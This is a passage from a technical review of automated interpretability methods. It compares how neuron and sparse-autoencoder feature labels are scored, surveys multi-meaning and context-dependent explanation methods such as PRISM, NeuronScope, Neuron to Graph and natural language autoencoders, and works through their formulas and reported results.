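Fuzzing scores matched human judgments at least as well as simulation scores did, at a fifth of the cost or less. Checking the labels for a million features with both fuzzing and detection would still cost about $12,600, over 60 times as much as writing them.

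Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored little better than those by Llama, and both were about as good as a person's. Supporters of short labels can take this to mean that models now explain neurons as well as people do, but it could also mean that neither people nor models can do much better in so little space.

### Doubts about the cheap scores

Two studies from 2026 suggest that these scores are less informative than they look. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

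$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variation between features, and the denominator is that variation plus the variation in one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that each feature's score stays the same whichever procedure is used.

When the researchers drew different activating examples from the same text collection, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for simulation scores was around zero. For detection scores, it was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so a researcher can report how well a set of labels does on average, but a single round of scores doesn't reliably identify the best-explained features.

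Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing had agreed best with human judgments, but it was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found another problem with fuzzing, using tests stored on Neuronpedia. The software cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked in these excerpts and almost never in the others. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the label, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

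Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counts them did nearly as well. The language models don't seem to have used this pattern, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The result shows that a high fuzzing score proves little about a label.

OpenAI's 2023 data has a similar flaw because it lists each neuron's strongest excerpts first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity in the first five excerpts gave a correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 from GPT-4's simulations.

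Chen also tested labels on excerpts cut at random positions. On these excerpts, across 49 features, a commercial scoring model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about when a feature fires, even when the test data lacks these patterns.

### Better labels in the same format

Some faults of short labels come from how the prompt presents evidence to the explainer. OpenAI's prompt listed every token with its activation beside it, which made the text hard to read. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared this prompt with four simpler ones. The best gave the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens, and used 959 tokens, compared with 2,338 for OpenAI's.

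With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this prompt raised the average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.21. Five of the authors rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. The prompt made no significant difference with GPT-4, presumably because GPT-4 could handle the harder format. Scores for randomly chosen neurons stayed around 0.12 with either model, so the prompt accounts for only a small part of neurons' low scores.

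Later methods give the explainer better evidence or test its labels more strictly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer weak activations as well as the strongest ones, but each label is still one sentence. Two language models test each other's labels, partly on excerpts where the feature is inactive but a similar one fires, which can expose a label that is too broad.

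Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose competing explanations and write prompts to test them. They report that this produces better explanations than a single attempt. The method is close to the test Leike described for the Canada neuron, and each label takes more work to produce.

Researchers can also make labels less vague without making them longer. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free English with short patterns in a structured language. These patterns were as accurate as ordinary labels, but shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they also helped people understand what features respond to.

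Choosing different units can also help. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored much higher than labels for neurons, although researchers disagree about whether features are better units in other respects.

### Finding a unit and knowing what it does

Like OpenAI, Choi and colleagues concede that their descriptions don't cover how the model uses a neuron. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but makes the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next. A label based on activations alone would miss this effect. Giving Llama the words that the feature promotes, along with the activations, corrected its explanation. A short label can therefore describe an effect on the output if someone has measured it.

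Paulo and colleagues test such labels by strengthening a feature while the model writes and checking whether the resulting text makes the label easier to predict. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. Discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score could therefore remove some whose effects are easy to describe.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish discovering unknown concepts from acting on known ones, and consider SAEs well suited to discovery. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can look for features that predict clicks and read their labels for ideas. The label only has to suggest a hypothesis, such as "surprise", which the researcher can then test on the headlines.

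Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) also used labels for only part of the work in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to find the features a model uses to answer questions about where objects are in an image. They narrowed more than a million features to a small set by measuring how each feature had changed in training and when it fired. They then used automatic and manual labels to check what these candidates responded to, and tested the features' function separately by ablation.

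Acting on a known concept is harder. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, in which SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary activations. Prompting worked better than using SAE features to steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations. These results concern the features more than their labels, but they show that finding a feature with the right name doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. Transluce's early users also found that steering needs labels precise enough to rule out related contexts where the neuron is irrelevant. Some neurons labelled "bible" fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

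Labels are weakest as evidence that something is absent. A safety researcher who searches a model's neuron labels for "deception" and finds nothing can't conclude that no neuron is involved in deception. A neuron may respond to deception and to other concepts, but have a label that mentions only one of the others.

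## Longer explanations and lists of separate meanings

If a neuron responds to both deception and cooking but its label mentions only cooking, the obvious remedy is to add deception to the label. Researchers can still explain individual neurons in ordinary language. The only change is that an explanation can have as many parts as the neuron has meanings.

The explanation then becomes a list of meanings. Researchers have to find those meanings and test whether the whole list predicts the neuron's activations better than one sentence would. They have made more progress on finding meanings than on testing lists.

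### Logical formulas

Longer explanations predate the 2023 work on language models. NetDissect, a method for image models, gave each neuron one concept from a fixed list. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended this method to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

Their main test was on ResNet-18, a model trained to recognise scenes. A neuron in this kind of model has a separate activation for each position in an image. Mu and Andreas used images in which people had marked the pixels that show each of 1,105 concepts, such as objects, parts and colours. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. If *M* is the set of those pixels and *L* is the set of pixels that fit a formula, the formula's score is their intersection over union (IoU):

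$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

The score is 1 only if the two sets are identical. The invented neuron from earlier fires on 3% of tokens, 2% because of trigger A and 1% because of trigger B. For this neuron, "A" scores 2/3, the vague sentence that matches 10% of tokens scores 3/10, and "A OR B" scores 1.

Mu and Andreas used a beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the best scores. It then extends each of these with one more concept, keeps the best ten of the new formulas, and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this can miss the best formula, and proposes a search that is guaranteed to find it.

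The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Some rise was inevitable, because a limit of ten also allows every shorter formula. The fit also remained loose. If a formula and a neuron covered the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that only 18% of the neuron's pixels were also covered by the formula.

The longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. NetDissect labeled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields scored 0.17. The neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general.

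That formula has many parts but arguably only one meaning. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like a list of three meanings, but the images showed that the neuron detects vertical rails, which the dataset had no concept for. The number of entries in an explanation depends partly on the available vocabulary, so this vocabulary can affect any method that counts a neuron's meanings.

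Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a small language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. One neuron fired when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not, which is a crude sign of contradiction. The better a neuron's explanation fit, the less accurate the model tended to be on inputs that activated that neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the image model, the correlation was positive (0.31). Well-explained neurons in the language model had often learned shortcuts.

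### Weighted sums

A logical formula treats a neuron as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that this discards information, especially since most methods look only at the strongest activations. They ablated every neuron in ResNet-50, a larger image model, and measured how the model's predictions changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for an average of only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half of images for 77%.

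They explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = w_1P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots + w_nP(c_n \mid x)$$

Here *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that concept *c* appears in image *x*, and *s*(*x*) is the predicted activation. One ResNet-50 neuron responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. With invented weights, its explanation might be 3 × snow + 1 × dog. A ski slope gets a predicted activation of 3, a dog on a lawn gets 1, and a husky in the snow gets 4. "Snow OR dog" would give all three images the same predicted activation. Methods based on the strongest activations missed the neuron's response to dogs.

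The weights come from images whose concepts are known, either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A first fit picks out promising concepts. A search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would improve the correlation on held-out images by less than 0.02. More complicated neurons therefore get longer explanations.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by simulation on images they had not used for fitting. The table compares the SigLIP version with CLIP-Dissect, the best of the one-concept methods they tested.

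| Image model | One concept | Weighted sum | Average number of concepts in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

The weighted sums score at least twice as high in every model. Length can't be the only reason, because the sums in the last two models average fewer than two concepts. Some of the gain must come from fitting concepts to the whole range of activations instead of the top images. Oikarinen and Weng don't report results for their own method with a single concept, which would have separated this effect from that of length. Going from exactly four concepts to exactly five raised the ResNet-50 score by about 0.02.

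The method benefited because the simulator was also a SigLIP model, though a different one. With a simulator from another family, the ResNet-50 scores were 0.30 and 0.17. Ablation scores were much lower, at 0.07 for the weighted sums and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect, so even the longer explanations capture little of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions.

A sum also can't express a condition. To describe a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't", it would need "stop after don't" as a separate concept, because separate weights for the two words would predict some activation for each word alone. A logical formula could use AND. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) keeps the logical formulas but gives a separate one for each range of activations.

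### PRISM: one label for each cluster of texts

Both methods need a fixed list of concepts, and nobody has a complete list for language. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* instead has a language model write the entries. PRISM is a three-step procedure for describing neurons and SAE features in language models.

It first runs the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and averages the unit's activation over each one. It ranks the excerpts by this average, divides the top 1% into 1,000 equal slices and takes one excerpt from each. This gives a wider range of examples than the few strongly activating excerpts OpenAI showed GPT-4, but leaves out the other 99% of the text.

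In the second step, another model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering method sorts the excerpts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, is then given the 20 strongest excerpts from each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short phrase for what they share, so each unit gets five labels. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods".

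PRISM always writes five labels, even for a unit with one meaning. To measure how different they are, the researchers turn each label into a list of numbers *e* and average the cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

PRISM's polysemanticity score measures how similar a unit's labels are to one another, so a lower score means the unit is more polysemantic. Labels for an SAE feature in Gemma 2 were the most alike. Labels for a Llama 3.1 8B neuron were often about as different from one another as labels drawn from unrelated neurons. Llama neurons may have many meanings, or many of the labels may be wrong. One member of the team also labelled and rated six units without seeing PRISM's labels, and these ratings agreed closely with the scores.

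PRISM can also give a neuron several labels when it has only one trigger. It groups excerpts by their overall subject, but a neuron may respond to just a few tokens in each. For example, a neuron that fires on dates could get one label about history and another about sport. Bağcı and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping activations according to the units that produced them.

### How PRISM's labels scored

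The description score adapts a test for image models from *CoSy* (2024). Gemini writes ten texts that fit a label, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these with its average activation on 1,000 random control texts. With *t* for the activations on the ten written texts and *c* for those on the controls, the score is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{10 \times 1000}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[c_i < t_j]$$

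The bracket is 1 when the written text activates the unit more than the control does, and 0 otherwise. The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of pairs for which the bracket is 1. A label unrelated to the unit should get an AUC of about 0.5.

The team tested about 60 units in each of four models and compared the results with those of existing methods that write a single description per unit. The single descriptions for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's 2023 explanations. Those for the other models come from Output-Centric, a method by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also considers how a unit affects the model's output.

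| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The team emphasises the first column, but that comparison gives PRISM five chances and the other method one. When the team gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52, as expected, but the best of five reached 0.65, which is as good as OpenAI's real explanations. PRISM's best label still beat the best random one by 0.20, so the labels do contain information about the neurons.

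The average better indicates whether a reader can trust an entry on the list. In GPT-2 XL, a typical PRISM label was about as good as OpenAI's sentence. This favours the list, because a reader learns more from five equally good labels than from one, at least when they describe different things. In Llama, a typical label was barely better than chance. The Gemma average was below chance, perhaps in part because the formula counts a tie as a loss and SAE features are inactive on most text.

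Labels also got worse when they came from weaker activations. With excerpts from the lowest quarter of the activation range, the best-of-five score in GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 to 0.69, close to the 0.65 for random labels. None of these scores measures how much of a neuron's activity the five labels cover together, so a list could get a perfect AUC for every entry and still omit a sixth trigger.

PRISM takes about nine minutes to describe one unit on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, describing the 458,752 neurons that Transluce labelled would take nearly eight years.

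### NeuronScope: conditions, clusters and revision

NeuronScope, the system Liu and colleagues used to count 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, works on descriptions instead of excerpts. GPT-4o writes several long descriptions of a neuron, covering every plausible trigger, and splits them into single conditions, which the system then clusters. The clustering algorithm sets the number of groups automatically, unlike PRISM's. The condition nearest the centre of each group represents that group.

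For example, GPT-4o wrote three descriptions of a neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, one about words such as "calculate", one about the beginnings of comments and code blocks, and one about faulty or unfinished code. It split them into 16 conditions, and the final explanation has six entries. Three of the six concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment, so they may well describe one meaning in different words. Neither of the two conditions about calculation is among the six. Overlapping entries can therefore make the count of meanings too high, and lost entries can make it too low.

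Liu and colleagues also chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often. These neurons may well have more meanings than neurons that rarely fire, so the counts may not hold for a typical neuron.

In the last stage, GPT-4o revises the entries. In each round, it proposes eight new versions of each entry and keeps the one that a simulator scores highest. Revision raises NeuronScope's scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. The only baseline with scores is NeuronScope without revision, which has the same number of entries for each neuron. The result is good evidence that revision helps, but revision would work just as well on a single sentence. To test whether lists help, Liu and colleagues would have had to compare them with the best single sentence for the same neurons.

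The other problem is what the scores measure. Liu and colleagues write *D<sub>k</sub>* for the texts that activate a neuron because of its *k*th meaning, and look for the description *E* that does best on those texts:

$$E_k^* = \arg\max_{E}\; \text{Score}(E, D_k)$$

An appendix defines this as the usual simulation score on held-out text. In both places, each description is scored separately, and the simulator never receives the whole list.

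A list of descriptions can be much less accurate than each description is on its own. Suppose a neuron fires on 3% of tokens: trigger A accounts for 2% of all tokens, and four rarer triggers account for 0.25% each. Each of five descriptions matches every instance of its own trigger, but also a further 1% of tokens on which the neuron is silent, and these tokens are different for each description. Each description gets a simulation score of about 0.99 when half of the test tokens are its own trigger and half are inactive tokens. Together, however, the five descriptions match 8% of all tokens, and the neuron fires on only 3%.

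On ordinary text, the list predicts firing on 8% of tokens, the 3% that are right and 5% that are wrong. With the formula for series of zeros and ones used earlier, its score is

$$\rho_{\text{list}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.92}{0.08 \times 0.97}} \approx 0.60$$

The description of A alone predicts firing on 3% of tokens and is right about 2%, which gives

$$\rho_A = \frac{0.02 - 0.03 \times 0.03}{0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 0.66$$

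The complete list scores lower than one of its entries alone because each rare trigger adds more false predictions than true ones. With more precise descriptions, the list would score higher than that entry. Separate scores for each entry aren't enough to distinguish these two cases.

### The comparison in NeuronScope's appendix

An appendix shows NeuronScope's descriptions of five Llama neurons beside those from the method of Choi and colleagues, but gives no scores. Most of the older method's descriptions are several sentences long, so this isn't a comparison with short labels either.

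The examples don't clearly favour the lists. For one neuron, the older method's description is names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla, especially near a mention of a university. NeuronScope's list has three entries: the token "Rolla" in any text, cities known for particular institutions, and any town anywhere in the world. These are one idea at three levels of generality, and they lead to different predictions about a sentence on a small village in Peru, so a reader would have to guess which entry to believe.

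Another neuron responds to words for sequences and combinations, such as "series" and "combo". One of its NeuronScope entries describes pairing "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game. This entry seems to describe a single excerpt, which is a risk when a system repeatedly revises an explanation to fit a few texts.

### Lists that start from the neuron's weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) comes closest to directly testing longer explanations. Its method, ROTATE, looks for a neuron's meanings in its weights. Multiplying these weights by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token gives a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. For a neuron with one clear concept, a few related tokens tend to have extreme scores while the rest are close to the average. Kurtosis measures how strongly the scores follow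 this pattern.

ROTATE starts from the neuron's weight vector *w* and searches for a vector *v* that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It does so by minimising

$$-\lambda \log(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where *z* now holds the token scores for *v*, and λ sets how much the kurtosis counts. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Each *v* is called a channel. A language model describes the channels from their top tokens and most strongly activating excerpts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash merges the descriptions into one for the neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones.

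Avrahamy and colleagues give causal evidence that the channels are separate parts of the neuron. When they removed a channel from a neuron's weights, activations fell almost to zero on that channel's excerpts and hardly changed on the others. PRISM and NeuronScope offer no such evidence for their clusters of texts or sentences.

The descriptions of the channels are less reliable. For each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that fit it and 40 that did not. A description passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the texts that fit. In one Llama layer 71% passed, but in the two Gemma 2 layers fewer than half did. Descriptions taken from other neurons passed 17% to 25% of the time.

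The team then compared the merged descriptions with Transluce's for 150 Llama neurons. They gave a Gemini model an excerpt that activated the neuron, along with both descriptions, and had it choose the one that better explained the activation. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the descriptions, and counted a tie if the two answers differed. On excerpts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of the time. Its advantage was smaller on the strongest excerpts, the kind Transluce had used to make its descriptions. This fits the complaint that short labels miss a neuron's weaker triggers.

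But the judge saw only excerpts on which the neuron fired. A description that mentions many things is more likely to cover any given excerpt, and this test doesn't penalize it for mentioning things that don't make the neuron fire. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the merged descriptions cover more of a neuron's activity, but weak evidence that they predict it better.

Bağcı and colleagues split a neuron's weights into subunits that add up to the original, so no part of the neuron is left out. Suppose a neuron gives weight 4 to an earlier unit that fires for dogs, 3 to one that fires for violins, and 2 to one that fires for both. Their method, DUNE, creates a dog subunit with weights (4, 0, 1) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 1), sharing the last weight equally. For an image with a dog, the three earlier units might have activations of 1, 0 and 1. The original neuron's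 weighted sum is then 6, and the subunits' sums are 5 and 1. The subunits' sums add up to the neuron's for every input, including inputs that nobody looked at when choosing the groups.

In the image model DINOv2, one-concept explanations predicted these subunits much better than they predicted the original neurons, with simulation scores of 34.1 and 10.5 respectively. The best SAE the team tested came close, at 33.0, but putting its reconstructions into the model lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 81.3%, while DUNE left accuracy unchanged. However, the violin subunit still adds 1 to the neuron's activation on a picture of a dog, which no one would expect from the label "violins".

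## Explanations that depend on context

A list of meanings shows what can make a neuron fire, but a reader may also need to know when each one does. A conditional explanation describes what a unit responds to, or what it does, under a stated condition.

The condition can be the surrounding text, as with the neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". It can be the strength of the activation, if a neuron responds weakly to one subject and strongly to another. Or it can be a single input, such as one token in one prompt, in which case the explanation applies only to that input.

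### The text around the trigger

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "deadline", but only after a date, as in "the 3 May deadline". In 100,000 tokens of text, "deadline" occurs 1,000 times, and 200 of those occurrences follow a date. An explanation that names only the word covers every firing, so its recall is 100%. But 800 of its 1,000 predictions are wrong, which makes its precision 20%. In the notation used earlier, the neuron fires on a share *q* = 0.002 of all tokens, the explanation predicts firing on *p* = 0.01, and both happen on *r* = 0.002:

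$$\rho = \frac{0.002 - 0.01 \times 0.002}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.002 \times 0.998}} \approx 0.45$$

Adding "after a date" removes all 800 false predictions and raises the correlation to 1. Even a condition that is too strict can help. If the explanation read "after a date that includes the year", and only half of the dates included the year, it would miss 100 firings, but the correlation would still be 0.71.

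The corrected explanation is still one short sentence, but the condition in it is hard to find. The excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly all have a date before "deadline". They also contain hundreds of other words, and few include a "deadline" on which the neuron doesn't fire, so an explainer that reads only these excerpts has little reason to mention the date.

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) finds the condition by editing text and measuring how the neuron responds. The software takes an excerpt that strongly activates the neuron and finds the token with the highest activation, here "deadline". It then removes every other token and restores the preceding ones one at a time, until the activation on "deadline" reaches half its original value. This pruning might leave "the 3 May deadline".

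Some of the remaining tokens may be irrelevant, so the software replaces each one in turn with a blank token and measures how far the activation falls. Blanking out "May" would lower it a lot, while "the" would make little difference. For each token that matters, the software uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to generate substitutes that fit the sentence. If the substitutes for "May" were "June" and "final", then "3 June deadline" would activate the neuron and "3 final deadline" would not. The software keeps a new text only if the activation stays above half of what it was before the change.

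Finally, the software merges the surviving texts into a graph. Each path leads from a trigger back through the context tokens it needs, with placeholders where any token will do. To predict the neuron's activation on a new token, the software looks for that token among the triggers and compares the preceding tokens with each path. If a path matches, the software predicts the activation stored with that path. Otherwise, it predicts zero. No language model has to interpret a sentence, so vague phrases like "related to" can't cause errors.

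Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they took the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations, used ten to build the graph and kept ten for testing. They counted the neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. For comparison, they made two lookup tables from the ten excerpts used to build the graph. One stored the highest activation seen on each token and ignored context. The other stored each token with the five tokens before it.

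| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Token and the five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The table that ignores context is in effect an unconditional explanation, and most of its predictions are false, as in the invented case. The table that requires five exact context tokens is usually right when it predicts a firing, but it misses most firings because the same six tokens rarely recur together. The graphs require only the context that matters. They keep most of the recall of the table that ignores context, are more precise than it, and have the highest F1 score in both layers (0.68 and 0.37).

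In the last layer, though, about six in ten of the graphs' predictions are false. Neurons in later layers need longer contexts and respond to more abstract concepts, while a graph stores exact tokens. A graph that contains "May" and "June" doesn't cover "October" unless an excerpt or a substitution supplied it. Foote and colleagues expect this problem to grow in larger models. They also chose a model whose activation function discourages polysemantic neurons, so an ordinary model would probably be harder to explain.

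The test also uses only excerpts from the 20 that activate a neuron most, so the results don't cover weaker activations or texts on which the neuron never fires. It compares graphs only with lookup tables, so it doesn't show whether a graph predicts a neuron better than a sentence by GPT-4 would.

Some individual neurons show the need for conditions more clearly than the averages do. One fires on a wide variety of apparently unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a sequence that has already occurred in the text. A list of its triggers would suggest many unrelated meanings, but the neuron has one simple meaning that lies entirely in the context. The researchers found it by searching for graphs in which the same token appears both as a trigger and as context. Another neuron, in the fifth layer, depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on an occurrence of "idae", the ending of family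 names such as Gekkonidae, at a distance that varies from text to text.

The graphs can also show several meanings for one neuron. One neuron's graph has three disconnected parts, one each for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase, and an English phrase about something fun and over the top. Each part includes the context for its meaning, which a plain list would omit. Building all 18,432 graphs took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, or about nine seconds each, but the model was tiny by current standards.

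### The strength of the activation

Mu and Andreas fitted their logical formulas only to a neuron's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues divide all of the neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering method, then search for a separate formula of three concepts for each range. They score each formula by IoU, as Mu and Andreas did, but count the neuron as active only on pixels whose activation lies within the range. The original search would take about an hour per range. They cut this to under two minutes by calculating an upper limit on each formula's score and skipping any that can't score highest.

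In ResNet-18, the scene-recognition model that Mu and Andreas also used, neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. An explanation based on its strongest activations would include only one of these. Neuron 455 responds to streets in every range, but the settings become more specific as activation rises, which La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Low activations tend to occur for general things such as buildings or sky, often in the area around the object that produces high activations.

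The average score across all five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for a single formula fitted to the strongest activations. The results for each range show where the improvement comes from. In the table, a default formula is one like "black OR blue OR grey", which fits almost any image. The search also returns such formulas for untrained networks, so they carry no information about a neuron.

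| Activation range | Average IoU | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

The ranges with the least meaningful formulas get the best scores. In the highest range, the new method does about as well as the old one. Readers gain formulas for the two or three middle ranges, which earlier methods ignored. These formulas fit slightly better than those for the highest range.

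La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full activation range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the strongest activations. Some of the increase arises simply because five formulas offer more chances of a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgment is subjective and that the results cover only images.

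*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, although the "neurons" it studies are coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers, not MLP neurons. Its inputs are labeled by concept, such as "question" or "command". A neuron's activations for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which differs from concept to concept. A researcher could edit only the activations in one concept's range, while ordinary ablation would disturb every concept that depends on the neuron.

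This works better the farther apart the distributions are. Suppose activations average 2 for questions and 5 for commands, each with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at 3.5 puts about 7% of each group on the wrong side. If commands averaged 3 instead, the best boundary would misplace about 31% of each group.

How often each meaning occurs also matters. If questions are 100 times as common as commands in the well-separated case, there are about 6.7 questions with an activation above 3.5 for every command. The "command" label would then be wrong for almost nine in ten activations in its range. Activation strength can therefore identify a rare meaning only if very few of the common meaning's activations fall in the same range.

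Explanations based on activation ranges can also mislead when two triggers occur together. The weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng predict a higher activation for a husky in the snow than for either a dog or a ski slope alone. A range-based method might treat that higher activation as a third meaning rather than the sum of two. But a weighted sum can't describe a neuron that responds weakly to general scenes and strongly to a specific object unless it includes concepts for both.

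### Natural language autoencoders

An explanation can also apply to a single input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn the activation vector at one token into a few short paragraphs of English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains the state of a whole layer rather than a single neuron. This avoids much of the trouble with polysemantic neurons, because a layer's activations together can distinguish meanings that a single neuron mixes.

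An NLA consists of two language models, each made from a copy of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector takes the place of one word, and writes an explanation. The activation reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to reproduce the original vector. It uses only the layers up to the one the vector came from.

With *h* for the original vector and *z* for the explanation, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

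$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text from which the reconstructor gets closer to the original. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

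The denominator is the error from always guessing the average vector. If that error is 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective does not require readable English. A verbalizer could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the team first trains both models on summaries by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude is given a piece of text and asked to name the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this starting point.

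The summaries alone usually give an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs for three Claude models. The explanations also became more informative in tests where the team knew what the vector should contain, although some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% in one classification test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one explanation by changing it and observing what the model did. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had already chosen the rhyme.

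The researchers rewrote this explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors, Δ. They then added this difference to the model's real activation vector at the line break, with a strength α:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

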